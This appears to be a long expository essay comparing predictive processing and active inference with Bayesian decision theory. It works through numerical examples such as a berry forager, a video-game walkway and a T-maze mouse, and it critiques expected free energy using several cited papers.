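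When the forager tasted a bitter berry, the observation had a probability of 0.32, so its surprise was 1.64 bits. If she kept her old probabilities (0.2 for poison and 0.8 for wholesome), F would be 1.92 bits. Moving to the exact posterior, 0.5 for each, would lower F to 1.64 bits. Changing her beliefs further can't reduce F, because the surprise doesn't depend on q. To get F below 1.64 bits, she would have to observe something else.

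That is where action comes in, because it can alter the signal to fit the prediction, as *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing* describes it.

### Movement as a fulfilled prediction

Vance gives the example of a person reaching for a cup. The intention is a pattern of activity in the high layers of the motor system. Each layer below turns it into more specific predictions, and the lowest layers predict the signals that sensors in the muscles would send if the arm were already moving. The arm is still at rest, so these predictions are wrong. Motor neurons in the spinal cord compare them with the actual signals and send the difference to the muscle fibres. The muscles contract, the arm moves as predicted and the error disappears.

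In most other theories of motor control, a controller works out which commands will move the hand to a cup, and the brain uses a copy of each command to predict the results. Clark explains in *Surfing Uncertainty* that active inference needs neither the controller nor the copy. It also has no separate function that penalizes features of a movement such as jerkiness or wasted energy. Instead, the brain makes smooth movements because it expects to make them. This requires the brain to learn a more complicated model. Clark quotes Friston as saying that there is "no free lunch" here, because restating a problem as one of inference doesn't reduce the computation it needs.

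Predictive processing also needs precision to explain why the arm moves at all. The brain has good evidence that the arm is at rest, and it could remove the prediction error by accepting that evidence instead of moving the arm. The usual answer, which Vance takes from Brown and colleagues (2013), is that the brain gives this evidence less weight than its prediction when it is about to move. Vance doubts that this can work for a whole movement, because people correct a reach as they make it, which requires tracking the arm accurately. In active inference, the pathways that would track the arm also carry the predictions that drive it. They would have to switch rapidly between signalling where the arm is and where it should be, and Vance doesn't see how the system would retain the intended path.

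He also considers people who have lost the sensory nerves from their limbs. Friston and his colleagues can explain why these patients can move. With no incoming signal to subtract, the motor neurons pass on the whole prediction as an error. But the muscles should then get very different instructions from normal, so the movements should go wrong, and they often do. Yet Rothwell and colleagues reported in 1982 that one such man could perform many learned hand movements quickly and accurately. In a 2003 study by Messier and colleagues, another patient, reaching with his eyes closed, made much larger errors than healthy people at slow and natural speeds, but not at high speed.

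Vance prefers a theory in which action prevents prediction error. The brain sends a command to the muscles through a separate channel and uses a copy of it to predict the sensations of the intended movement. Those predictions would be wrong if the arm stayed still, so moving it prevents an error. On this view, people who have lost sensation can still make fast movements because even healthy people use little feedback during them.

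The evidence comes from only a few patients, and they might have learned to send different predictions to their muscles. Vance rejects this possibility partly because he knows of no period of relearning after the nerve damage, which is weak evidence if nobody looked for one. His better argument is that the man in the 1982 study could still drive his old car, even at night, but found it impossible to learn to drive a new one. If he had relearned how to control his limbs for the old car, he should have been able to do the same for a new one.

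Clark says that someone could reject the idea that predictions serve as motor commands and still accept his broader view that perception and action work together to reduce prediction error. But a version of predictive processing with a separate controller relies on the standard theory to explain movement.

### Choosing between plans

A reflex can carry out a reach, but something else has to determine what to reach for. Burr's *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain* discusses an objection from Basso (2013) that a distant goal doesn't determine the steps towards it. Someone who predicts having lunch could fulfil the prediction in many ways, including some that take much longer than necessary.

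Burr's answer draws on the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's idea that the brain prepares several available actions at once, and that these inhibit one another until one prevails. In an experiment that Cisek and Kalaska discuss, monkeys saw two possible targets for a reach and had to remember both until a cue indicated the correct one. While they waited, activity in the premotor cortex represented both reaches. The cue then strengthened the activity for the correct reach and suppressed the activity for the other. This suggests that the brain represents options for action before choosing between them, but it doesn't explain what makes one option better than another. Cisek's model explains that partly by predictions of reward.

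Active inference compares plans by their expected free energy. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, trace the idea to a paper by Friston and colleagues in 2015. Suppose the agent is considering a plan π. Let q(o | π) be the probability of each observation if it follows the plan, and let C(o) be another set of probabilities that expresses which observations it prefers. Then:

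G(π) = − Σ q(o | π) × log₂ C(o) − Σ q(o | π) × D(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))

The first sum, including its minus sign, is small when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second is the plan's information gain about the state of the world. A plan's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of −G, so plans with a lower G are more probable. Most versions also multiply G by a precision, which sets how strongly the choice favors plans with a lower G.

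The preferences in C take the form of prior probabilities. Bayesian decision theory would give a full stomach a high utility, whereas active inference gives it a high probability, as if the agent expected to be full. If the agent assumes it will observe what it prefers, it can infer which plan it is probably following.

For example, suppose the forager can either taste a berry or walk on, and nothing happens afterwards. As before, she gives poison a probability of 0.2, so she expects a bitter taste with probability 0.32. Her preferences are 0.35 for a mild taste, 0.30 for a bitter one and 0.35 for no taste.

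| Plan | Preference term (bits) | Information gain (bits) | G (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste a berry | 1.59 | 0.18 | 1.40 |
| Walk on | 1.51 | 0 | 1.51 |

If only preferences counted, she would walk on. The information gain makes tasting the better plan, with a probability of 0.52. If she already knew that the bush was wholesome, she would learn nothing about it by tasting, and walking on would have the lower score. The information counts even though she has no later decision to use it for, which is one reason to ask whether G and expected utility always rank the same plan best.

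Junker and colleagues divide the same score into risk and ambiguity. Risk is how far the observations the agent expects diverge from those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would remain, on average, if the agent knew the state of the world. For the taste, risk is 0.68 bits and ambiguity is 0.72, which again add up to 1.40.

### What Clark means by "action-oriented"

Clark thinks that a brain that works by predictive processing builds action-oriented representations. These represent how things are and, once the brain has weighted prediction errors by their precision, also prescribe "how to act and respond". They represent what psychologists call affordances, the opportunities that an environment offers to a particular creature. He regards a percept as an attempt to divide the world up "in ways apt for the engagement of that world", rather than as a neutral hypothesis about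 it, and he adds that the only point of perceptual inference is to prescribe action.

This part of the theory comes closest to Falkovich's claim that action drives the map, and it is most convincing for predictions about the body. When the forager's brain predicts the feeling of an outstretched arm, the prediction both describes a state of her arm and brings it about, so her brain doesn't need a separate step to turn the description into an instruction.

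The argument is weaker for the rest of what she perceives. No reflex fulfils a prediction about the colour of a berry. Rao and Ballard's network had no body and took no actions, yet it learned about long lines because they were common in its images. Clark himself remarks that such a network would learn something different in an underwater world. Error correction explains why the network learned the regularities of its surroundings, but the theory also needs an account of how an animal's needs affect which errors it corrects to explain why the animal learns the regularities it can use.

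### The dark room

If creatures act to reduce prediction error, they should look for predictable surroundings. A dark, silent room is about as predictable as a place can be, but people don't spend their lives in one.

Falkovich answered this objection by appealing to evolution. He compared the human body, which suits a certain way of life, to a prior that its owner can't update away. People are in effect predicting that they will be well fed, in good company and learning new things, so lying hungry in the dark produces an error that only leaving can remove. The formula for G gives a similar result. If C gives being hungry in the dark a probability of 0.01, staying there has a preference term of 6.6 bits, however predictable the room is. Information gain is another reason to leave, as long as there is something outside to learn.

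An expectation can only produce action if it persists despite contrary evidence. Junker and colleagues describe a difficulty with this that the philosopher Colin Klein raised. A thirsty person who expects to drink must not give up the expectation just because she has gone without water for hours, or she would never look for water. But she should give it up if she learns that the water is contaminated. She could build in that exception, but she would need a practically endless list of others. Vance similarly argues that unrevisable predictions may work for blood sugar, where the target hardly changes, but people revise most of their goals all the time.

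Bayesian decision theory can explain why a thirsty person doesn't drink water once she learns it is contaminated. She still wants to be healthy and no longer thirsty, and only her belief about what drinking the water would do has changed.

Demski accepted that built-in expectations could make the theory fit what people do, but he didn't think this was a reason to believe it. He illustrated this with an "anti-PP" theory, in which creatures act to *maximise* prediction error and evolution has made food and sex seem improbable to them. He didn't believe this theory either, but he found it more plausible than predictive processing because people stare at surprising things, play and explore.

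Suppose an agent's preferences, written as probabilities, are 0.6 for being fed, 0.3 for being hungry and 0.1 for being ill. We can reverse them by dividing 1 by each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

| Outcome | Original prior | Surprise (bits) | Reversed prior | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| Hungry | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.22 | 2.17 |
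| Ill | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Because the two surprises add up to about 3.9 bits in every row, an agent that minimises surprise under the original prior ranks all its options exactly as an agent that maximises surprise under the reversed prior does, even when outcomes are uncertain. We therefore can't tell from their choices which theory is true.

So if the priors can be anything that fits the behaviour, "minimise surprise" has no content of its own as a theory of choice. Independent evidence about the priors, such as the range of temperatures in which a body can survive, would give it some. Demski's reversal also doesn't apply to one component of expected free energy. Once the preferences are fixed, the formula determines how much of them the agent will give up for a bit of information, and an experiment could prove this prediction wrong. Active inference therefore has a better answer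 to Demski than Falkovich's appeal to evolved expectations.

### Which act caused the error?

Demski's credit-assignment problem arises when an agent has to avoid later errors as well as correct its predictions. Suppose the forager expects to sleep well but falls ill in the night. She can correct this prediction by expecting to be ill, but that won't help her stay well tomorrow. For that, she needs to know whether the berries, the mushrooms or the stream water made her ill. The error doesn't contain this information, so she needs a model of what each act causes.

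Reflexes avoid the problem because the spinal cord's wiring already connects each sensor to the right muscle, but no reflex connects a stomach ache to a berry eaten six hours earlier.

Active inference can meet the objection because it includes a model of this kind. Junker and colleagues describe the usual implementation, which has three tables of probabilities. Table A contains the probability of each observation in each state of the world. Table B contains the probability that one state will follow another under each plan. Table C contains the preferences. The agent uses B and A to predict what it would probably observe under a plan, then scores the plan before acting.

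Demski's argument therefore shows why the theory needs more than error correction. When the agent learns table B from experience, it learns what its actions do much as any other Bayesian agent does.

### Beliefs without desires?

Philosophers also disagree about Table C. According to a view they trace to David Hume, beliefs alone never move anyone to act. The forager's belief that there are berries on the hill leads her to climb it only if she wants berries. Predictive processing was appealing partly because it seemed to need only one kind of mental state, the prediction.

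Junker and colleagues argue that only one version of predictive processing does without separate desires. In this version, which they call optimistic predictive processing, an agent acts because it stubbornly predicts good outcomes. In the other, preference predictive processing, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy. They give the example of an agent of the second kind that prefers to see red but lives in a world where everything is blue. The agent learns that it will see blue and updates its table A, but its table C still ranks red above blue. Its beliefs are therefore separate from its desires, as Hume's followers say people's are.

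The example works only if the evidence that changes A does not change C. Sajid and colleagues (2021) developed a version in which the agent also learns its preferences by Bayesian updating, so that it comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. In their simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this agent to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that spaghetti is the favourite. People, however, can often tell after one bite whether they like something.

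Predictive processing can explain how people learn what they want if preferences are separate from beliefs and change by different rules. But the theory then resembles Bayesian decision theory, which has always had both probabilities and utilities. Treating preferences as only beliefs keeps the theory simple, but its explanation of agency is then incomplete.

Defenders of active inference have given different replies. Clark (2020) argues that desires are predictions over various timescales, and that their precision determines how strongly they motivate. In *Surfing Uncertainty*, he says that the model absorbs the functions of reward without eliminating them. In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describe a preference as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter, and say that this belief replaces the notion of value. Smith and colleagues (2022), by contrast, identify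 parts of the formula for expected free energy with desires and see no conflict with the everyday distinction between beliefs and desires.

In reply to the textbook, Junker and colleagues say that "belief" is a technical term for any set of probabilities, and that what matters is how the agent uses them. This seems right, since a set of probabilities that guides choice and persists despite contrary evidence functions as a desire, whatever we call it. Clark's proposal is harder to dismiss this way, because it really has only one kind of state. But Clark has to explain why some predictions are so precise that they override the evidence. If the agent raised their precision whenever it wanted something, the explanation would rely on the desires that the theory was supposed to replace.

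A more radical reply is that the free-energy principle rules out desires for every living thing. Junker and colleagues answer that this depends on how one reads the principle. If it means only that organisms behave *as if* they minimised free energy, the mechanism that produces their behaviour could still include desires.

Vance avoids the harder side of the dilemma at the level of movement, because his controller issues the commands for a desired outcome and the brain's predictions don't have to. But he still holds that everything the mind does serves to minimise prediction error, so he also needs to explain where desired outcomes come from. Active inference explains this with table C. If that table is separate from the agent's beliefs, the clearest difference between the choices of an active inference agent and those of an ordinary Bayesian agent is that the active inference agent values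 information for its own sake.

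## If computation were free, would the two theories choose differently?

Suppose two agents have the same model of the world, update it exactly and can compare every possible plan, but one follows Bayesian decision theory and the other follows active inference. Any difference between their choices must then come from how they score plans. Versions of active inference differ in how they do this. Demski described an agent that assumes it has succeeded and infers what it probably did to get there, while most of the recent literature uses expected free energy.

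### Assuming success

Demski's example is a video game. The player stands beside a chest at one end of a narrow walkway over an abyss. Opening the chest brings success 10% of the time, and otherwise the walkway disappears. A box on the other side, thirty steps north, always brings success. The player knows all this, so walking to the box has the higher expected utility.

An agent that plans by conditioning on success needs a prior probability for each of its own actions. Suppose it has five actions at every step (moving in one of four directions or opening whatever is in front of it) and treats them as equally likely. The probability that it opens the chest at once and succeeds is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The probability that it walks north thirty times and then opens the box is 0.2³¹, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Given success, opening the chest is about 10²⁰ times as probable as walking directly to the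 box and opening it, so the agent opens the chest.

The calculation is correct, but its result is how a player who pressed buttons at random would most probably have won. Decision theory compares plans by the probability of success given each plan, without using the plan's prior probability.

If the agent instead gave the two plans equal prior probability, conditioning on success would favour the walk by ten to one. An agent that drew its plan from this distribution would still open the chest one time in eleven. Demski noted that such agents keep using inferior plans in proportion to their chance of success, long after there is nothing more to learn from them.

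The standard fix is to condition on success repeatedly. In each round, the agent uses its updated plan probabilities as a new prior, multiplies each by the plan's probability of success and rescales the results. After n rounds, the weight of opening the chest before rescaling is 0.2 × 0.1ⁿ, while the weight of the walk is still 0.2³¹ because the walk always succeeds.

| Rounds | Weight of the chest | Weight of the walk | Probability of the walk, if these are the only two plans |
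|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻² | 2.1 × 10⁻²² | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.1 × 10⁻²² | 0.10 |
| 21 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2.1 × 10⁻²² | 0.52 |
| 22 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 2.1 × 10⁻²² | 0.91 |
| 25 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻²² | 0.9999 |

The walk takes the lead after 21 rounds. With enough rounds, the plan with the highest probability of success always wins if its prior isn't zero. An agent with unlimited computing power can run as many rounds as it likes, so the walkway is a serious objection only to agents that condition once or a few times.

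Demski also made nearly the opposite complaint, that this kind of planning is too similar to ordinary decision theory to explain the biases attributed to it. Some supporters connect it with wishful thinking, or with people's inability to imagine their own death. But an agent that uses this method to avoid death has to start from a realistic model of how it could die, or it couldn't find plans that prevent it.

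### Utility as log-probability

The repair leads to a more general rule. Multiplying a plan's prior by its success probability p for n rounds gives it a weight of prior × pⁿ, which is the same as prior × exp(n × ln p). The logarithm of the success probability therefore acts as a utility. If we replace it with any expected utility EU, the probability of plan π becomes:

P(π) ∝ prior(π) × exp(β × EU(π))

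This rule is called softmax choice, and the number β sets how strongly the agent favours better plans. When β is zero, the agent follows its prior, and as β grows, it chooses the best plan almost every time. Psychologists and economists often use the rule to model people who make mistakes, because it makes serious mistakes less probable than minor ones.

Control as inference covers methods that use probabilistic inference to find actions. They often treat the exponential of a reward as the probability of success, which makes utilities and log-probabilities interchangeable. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). An outcome whose utility is one nat higher is about 2.7 times as probable under the agent's preferences.

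When outcomes are uncertain, it matters whether the agent averages utilities before or after exponentiating them. Suppose a safe act has a utility of 6, and a gamble has a utility of 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble's expected utility is 5, so softmax choice with β = 1 makes the safe act about 2.7 times as probable as the gamble. If the agent instead conditions on success outcome by outcome, it averages the exponentials of the utilities. That average is (e¹⁰ + e⁰)/2, or about 11,000, for the gamble and e⁶, or about 400, for the safe act, so the gamble is about 27 times as probable.

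In effect, this agent assumes that it will be lucky. More rounds of conditioning make the error worse because the gamble starts with the higher weight. Making success probabilities rise in proportion to utility fixes the error. If the success probabilities are 0.6 for the safe act and 0.5 for the gamble, repeated conditioning selects the safe act, as expected utility does.

Active inference also uses softmax choice, with −G in place of expected utility, and this can bring back a version of the walkway problem. Of the possible plans of 31 actions, 5³⁰ begin by opening the chest and only one is the direct walk. Leaving information gain aside, an agent that draws a whole plan at random in proportion to exp(−G) is more likely to begin with the chest than to take the direct walk unless it prefers success to failure by about 54 nats. An agent that takes the single plan with the lowest G avoids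 this problem because the number of worse plans doesn't affect its choice.

### The maze simulations

The best-known evidence that the two theories choose differently comes from simulations of a mouse in a T-shaped maze. *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa et al., 2021) compares three agents. Cheese is in either the left or the right arm, with equal probability, and a cue in the lower arm indicates which. The mouse starts in the centre and can move twice, but it can't leave the left or right arm once it enters. Finding the cheese has a utility of 6, entering the wrong arm −6, and everything else 0. The arm with the cheese provides the reward 98% of the time.

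Over 50 trials, the agent that minimised expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese every time. The agent that maximised information gain went to the cue but ignored the cheese. The agent that maximised expected utility was equally likely to visit the cue or stay in the centre on its first move, and its total score was much lower than the first agent's. Sajid and colleagues concluded that an agent maximising expected utility fails to seek informative cues, and that decision theory is optimal only in special conditions.

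The third agent, however, isn't the Bayesian planner that works out the value of its future beliefs. Each agent chose among ten fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left" and "cue, then right". None of them is the best policy, "cue, then whichever arm it indicates". Before the mouse has seen the cue, the left arm is as likely to be wrong as right, so "cue, then left" has an expected utility of zero, as do the other nine sequences. The third agent was indifferent because its list didn't include the best policy.

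A Bayesian agent that plans over belief states knows that it will see the cue before it makes its second move. It can expect 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76 from following the cue, against zero from entering an arm at random. It therefore goes to the cue first, even without a bonus for curiosity. When the simulated agent happened to visit the cue, it used it to choose the correct arm. It updated its beliefs correctly, but when it planned, it didn't take into account that it would make those updates.

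Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, makes the same objection in economic terms. With payoffs of 1 and −1, entering an arm at random is a lottery worth 0, and following the cue is a lottery worth 1. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore prefers to follow the cue.

The active inference agent chose well for a different reason. By the formula for G, visiting the cue has an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Entering an arm straight away gains slightly less, 0.60 nats, because the reward there is a slightly unreliable sign of where the cheese is. The preference term is the same for every sequence at the start, so the mouse goes to the cue because of this small difference in information. If the lower arm contained only a fair coin about to be tossed, seeing the result would also gain 0.69 nats, and the mouse would go there just as readily.

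### Planning as if nothing more will be learned

The T-maze comparison changes both the score and whether the agent takes future learning into account. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) separates these changes by describing both theories as planning over beliefs.

A Bayes-optimal agent plans what it would do under each posterior that an observation might produce. The standard version of expected free energy predicts how the world will change under a plan, but leaves out how future observations will change the agent's beliefs. If the forager gives poison a probability of 0.2, she plans as if it will still be 0.2 after she tastes the food, even though she will update when she tastes it. Wei calls this an open-loop model of belief.

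Expected free energy then adds information gain to the score. Two choices about how to build the agent therefore give four kinds of planner:

| | No bonus for information | Bonus for information |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as if it will not learn later | Naive planner, including Sajid and colleagues' third agent | Standard expected free energy |
| Plans over future beliefs | Bayes-optimal planner | "Sophisticated" expected free energy |

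Friston and colleagues introduced the sophisticated version in 2021. The documentation of pymdp, a software library for active inference, describes it as a separate planner and applies both versions to finding the best policy in a T-maze. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) extends the method so that an agent also plans for what it will learn about the parameters of its model, such as how likely its actions are to have particular effects.

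The bonus makes sense as a substitute for planning over future beliefs. Wei proved that the advantage of taking an observation into account is at least zero and at most:

R/(1 − γ) × √(2 × information gain)

Here R is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. By this limit, an observation with no information gain has no value for later decisions. But the limit is only a maximum, so an observation with a large gain can still be worth nothing. In a single decision with payoffs between 0 and 10, for example, the same reasoning allows a test with a gain of 0.19 nats to be worth up to about 6, when it may be worth only 1.

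Wei's main theorem compares how much reward the naive planner and the standard active inference agent could lose relative to the Bayes-optimal policy. For the naive planner, the loss is at most:

A/(1 − γ) + (K + 1) × γ × R × I/(1 − γ)²

For the active inference agent, the limit is lower by:

(K + 1) × I/(1 − γ)

I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. A measures how far the optimal policy's actions fall short by the planner's own standards. K is an upper limit on how much more often the planner reaches any combination of belief and action than the optimal policy does.

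The reduction can be small. The bonus removes a fraction (1 − γ)/(γ × R) of the second term in the naive planner's limit. With γ = 0.9 and R = 3, that is about 4%. With γ = 0.99 and the same R, it is about 0.3%, because the agent gives more weight to rewards far in the future.

The theorem also depends on several assumptions. The preferences must be strong enough that, on average, an observation improves the expected reward by at least as much as it reduces the information still to be gained. The active inference agent must evaluate the optimal policy's actions at least as well as the naive planner does. And every step must provide at least 2 nats of information gain under each policy compared.

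The last assumption makes the algebra work, but it is very restrictive. An agent can gain 2 nats from an observation only if the observation has at least eight possible values. In the T-maze, the standard example in this field, observations have only seven. The mouse is also uncertain only about which of two arms holds the cheese, so it can gain at most 0.69 nats in total, and the theorem doesn't apply. Wei defends the assumption as pessimistic, arguing that many real problems become almost fully observable after a few steps and that the planners then hardly differ.

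The theorem also compares upper limits on the loss, so an agent with a smaller upper limit won't necessarily lose less. Wei's result gives a good reason to expect the bonus to help a planner that ignores future learning, but no reason to add it to one that already takes future learning into account.

### What the bonus costs

A Bayes-optimal planner with the bonus added counts information twice, once for the better decisions it allows and once for its own sake. For example, suppose the agent can have either the useful test described earlier, which raised expected utility by 1, or the twenty irrelevant coin tosses, which raised it by 0. It can have only one of them before it decides, and it learns nothing from the final payoff.

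The test provides 0.19 nats and the coin tosses 13.86. Let λ be the number of nats that one unit of utility is worth to the agent. Its scores are:

Test: 7λ + 0.19

Coins: 6λ + 13.86

The agent runs the test only if λ is greater than about 13.7. Otherwise it watches the coins and then decides without running the test, although it knows the coins are irrelevant to the decision.

With λ at 13.7, the agent's preferences make a payoff of 10 about 10⁵⁹ times as probable as a payoff of 0. With forty coins instead of twenty, λ would have to be about 27.5. No finite value of λ protects the agent from every irrelevant source of information. Wei says more generally that a sophisticated agent approaches Bayes-optimal behaviour as λ increases and may be "distracted" if λ is too low.

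A defender of active inference could reply that nobody would model the problem this way. The modeller could leave the coins out of the agent's model, so that watching them provides no information about any state it represents, but then the modeller has already decided what is relevant. The modeller could also change the preferences. The example follows Wei's method of converting rewards into preferences, which gives equally good observations equal log-probability. The modeller could instead give "watching coins" as a whole the same probability as "not watching", and divide it equally among the million or so possible sequences. Each sequence would then be 13.86 nats less preferred, which exactly cancels the information gain. This removes the distraction, but the agent's choice now depends on how finely the modeller divides up the observations, even though the payoffs haven't changed.

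The two theories can also differ when an agent has no later decision to make. Suppose its preferences assign a probability of 0.4 to soup and 0.3 each to rice and noodles. It can have soup for certain, or a lottery that gives rice or noodles with equal probability, and it will see which meal it gets. Soup has an expected free energy of −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. The lottery has a preference term of −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, minus an information gain of 0.69, so its expected free energy is 0.51.

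The active inference agent takes the lottery, although it prefers soup to either of the meals it might get. No agent that maximises the expected utility of its meals can do this, because a lottery's expected utility always lies between the utilities of its prizes. The active inference agent does it because its expected free energy is lower when the meals a plan provides are closer to its preferred distribution, which is soup 40% of the time and each of the other meals 30% of the time.

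Sharper preferences change the result here as well. The agent takes the soup if it multiplies its log-preferences by more than about 2.4 before rescaling them. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't affect choices in Bayesian decision theory, but in active inference it changes how much of what it likes the agent will give up for information. This trade-off is an additional claim about the agent. It could be accurate for people or animals that enjoy finding things out, but an agent can value useful information without it.

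### Does active inference contain decision theory?

Sajid and colleagues argue that decision theory is a special case of active inference. If we remove the preferences from expected free energy, we get the rule for choosing the most informative experiment, which statisticians call optimal Bayesian design. If we remove the information gain, we get the expected value of the log-preferences, which has the form of an expected utility.

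This is correct as a statement about the formula. Exponentiating any utilities over a finite set of outcomes and rescaling them to sum to one gives preferences whose logarithms equal the original utilities plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of plans. The special case includes full Bayesian planning if the agent uses the sophisticated version of active inference. Kuhn accepts that active inference covers agents that only maximise reward, both when they can observe the state of the world and when they can't but update their beliefs exactly.

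The simulations support the weaker claim that an agent shouldn't plan as if it will learn nothing more. When Sajid and colleagues remove information gain from standard expected free energy, they get the naive planner in the table, which plans this way and doesn't visit the cue. Bayesian decision theory doesn't recommend planning this way.

Kuhn also discusses a version of the T-maze by Da Costa and colleagues (2024) in which the mouse can leave a wrong arm. A correct guess lets it collect 2 over two periods, and a wrong guess loses 1 and then gains 1. Guessing is therefore worth 1 on average, the same as visiting the cue and then collecting 1 for certain, so an agent whose utility equals reward is indifferent. Da Costa and colleagues want an agent that avoids the risk and seeks the information, and their expected-utility agent doesn't meet this standard. Kuhn replies that the agent only needs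 a utility that rises more slowly as rewards get larger, such as the square root of total reward. Guessing is then worth 0.71 on average, while visiting the cue is still worth 1.

Economists have long used such utilities to describe people who dislike risk. Kuhn's example of a paraglider shows what they add. The paraglider can try for a mountain 1 kilometre high, with a 0.6 probability of reaching the top, or one 1.5 kilometres high, with a probability of 0.4. Failing on either means ending up in a chasm worth 0. Both options have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and equally unpredictable outcomes, so an active inference agent with heights as its log-preferences is indifferent. An agent whose utility is the square root of height prefers the lower, safer mountain, which has an expected utility of 0.6 compared with 0.49 for the higher one. If utility is the square of height, the agent prefers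 the higher mountain, because its expected utility is 0.9 and the lower one's is still 0.6.

This example is less damaging to active inference than Kuhn suggests, because a modeller can write the square roots into the preferences. The agent would then choose the safer mountain too. Kuhn doubts that active inference can allow each agent its own utilities, because its supporters want to derive behaviour from physics. That is an objection to their philosophy, but the formula for G allows such preferences.

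Decision theory can contain active inference in the same sense. Wei rewrites expected free energy as an ordinary reward that depends on the agent's beliefs and actions, together with a rule for how those beliefs change. An agent that maximises expected utility will choose as the sophisticated agent does if its utility function also rewards information. Wei also mentions the complete class theorem from statistics. On one reading of the theorem, any set of choices is optimal for any reward function if we attribute suitable prior beliefs to the agent.

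Each theory can describe the other's choices if we add enough to its utilities or its priors. This makes it hard to argue that active inference is the deeper theory on the grounds that it includes decision theory as a special case. It is more useful to compare the theories with the payoffs held fixed. They then lead to different choices, because the active inference agent gets a bonus for gaining information and sometimes gives up payoff for information it can't use.

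### Which expected free energy follows from the theory?

A defender could accept these drawbacks if the bonus followed from the principle behind active inference. The argument would be that a brain minimises free energy when it perceives, so it should choose the actions it expects to lead to low free energy. But it is hard to work out what the expected value of free energy is.

When an agent holds the exact posterior, its variational free energy equals the surprise of what it has observed. If the surprise comes from the agent's preferences C, we might expect the average over future observations to be:

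− Σ q(o | π) × ln C(o)

This is the preference term alone. Minimising it is the same as maximising expected utility, with no bonus for information.

Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, identifies the steps that lead to the standard formula instead. The calculation starts with the average of −ln p(s, o), where p is the agent's model of states and observations, and subtracts the uncertainty about the state that will remain after the observation. The standard derivation then makes two approximations:

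- It replaces the uncertainty that will remain after the observation with the uncertainty before it, as if the agent would learn nothing.
- It replaces p(s, o) with the agent's future posterior for the state multiplied by the preferred probability of the observation. This replacement assumes that the agent does learn.

The second approximation turns the first part of the calculation into the preference term plus the uncertainty after the observation. Subtracting the uncertainty before the observation gives the standard formula, the preference term minus the information gain. So the bonus appears because the agent learns in only one part of the calculation. With the second approximation alone, the two uncertainties are equal and cancel, leaving only the expected utility.

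Kenny also derives the result without either approximation. A plan's score is then the divergence of the states the agent predicts from the states it prefers, plus the entropy of its observations, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Lower scores are better, so this version penalises unpredictable observations. If two plans lead to the same states but the agent sees a cue under only one of them, the plan with the cue scores worse.

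Kenny prefers to drop the entropy and use the divergence of states as a single objective for perception and action. He presents it as a way to balance exploring and exploiting, because it is never smaller than an expression that includes information gain. But his algebra reduces that expression to one that rewards variety in the predicted states and has no separate term for information gain.

Kuhn starts from expected utility and reaches a similar result. His agent begins with default probabilities for what will happen and incurs a penalty proportional to its divergence from them. Economists and computer scientists use this penalty to represent limited deliberation. The probabilities that best balance utility against the penalty then serve as the agent's preferences, and it chooses the action whose predicted results diverge least from them. This is the same as minimising expected free energy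 if the agent can observe the state of the world. Otherwise, expected free energy exceeds Kuhn's score by the ambiguity of the observations. For the forager's taste, with its risk of 0.68 bits and ambiguity of 0.72, Kuhn's score would be 0.68 and expected free energy is 1.40.

One step in Kuhn's derivation is weak because it assumes that the preferred distribution is the same for every action and treats a normalising term as constant, although that term generally varies between actions. The connection is also less helpful to active inference when computation is free, because without a penalty for deliberation Kuhn's agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser does.

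The versions differ even on whether to look at a cue. Suppose the cue is perfectly clear and has two equally likely values, the agent likes seeing either value as much as seeing nothing, and looking doesn't affect the state of the world or any later decision.

| How the agent scores plans | Effect of seeing the cue |
|---|---|
| Expected surprise (Kenny's second approximation only) | None |
| Standard expected free energy (both approximations) | Better by 0.69 nats |
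| Expected free energy without approximations | Worse by 0.69 nats |
| Kenny's divergence of states | None |
| Kuhn's score, as the paper decomposes it | Better by 0.69 nats |

Another small change in the definitions matters. Wei shows that the standard formula depends on predicting the state at each future time separately. If the agent instead uses the joint probability of a whole sequence of states, minimising the original form of expected free energy becomes a known shortcut from robotics and planning, in which the agent assumes that it will soon see the state of the world directly. Such an agent has no reason to gather information, because it expects to learn the state whatever it does.

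Expected free energy can also be derived from the physics of systems that persist over time, without treating the formula as an average of future free energies. According to Wei, this derivation must assume that an agent's future actions are exactly as unpredictable as its future observations. Whether real environments satisfy this assumption is an open question. The T-maze gives some reason to doubt it, since a mouse that always visits the cue first makes a completely predictable first move and then sees a cue it can't predict at all.

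## What does limited computation take away from the Bayesian account?

The comparison so far has assumed that both agents have exact posteriors and enough time to score every plan, but real agents have neither. An agent would need 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, to store a probability for every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts. At eight bytes each, these would fill 9 million gigabytes. A single observation can change all of them, and a computer that revised a billion per second would take 13 days to update them.

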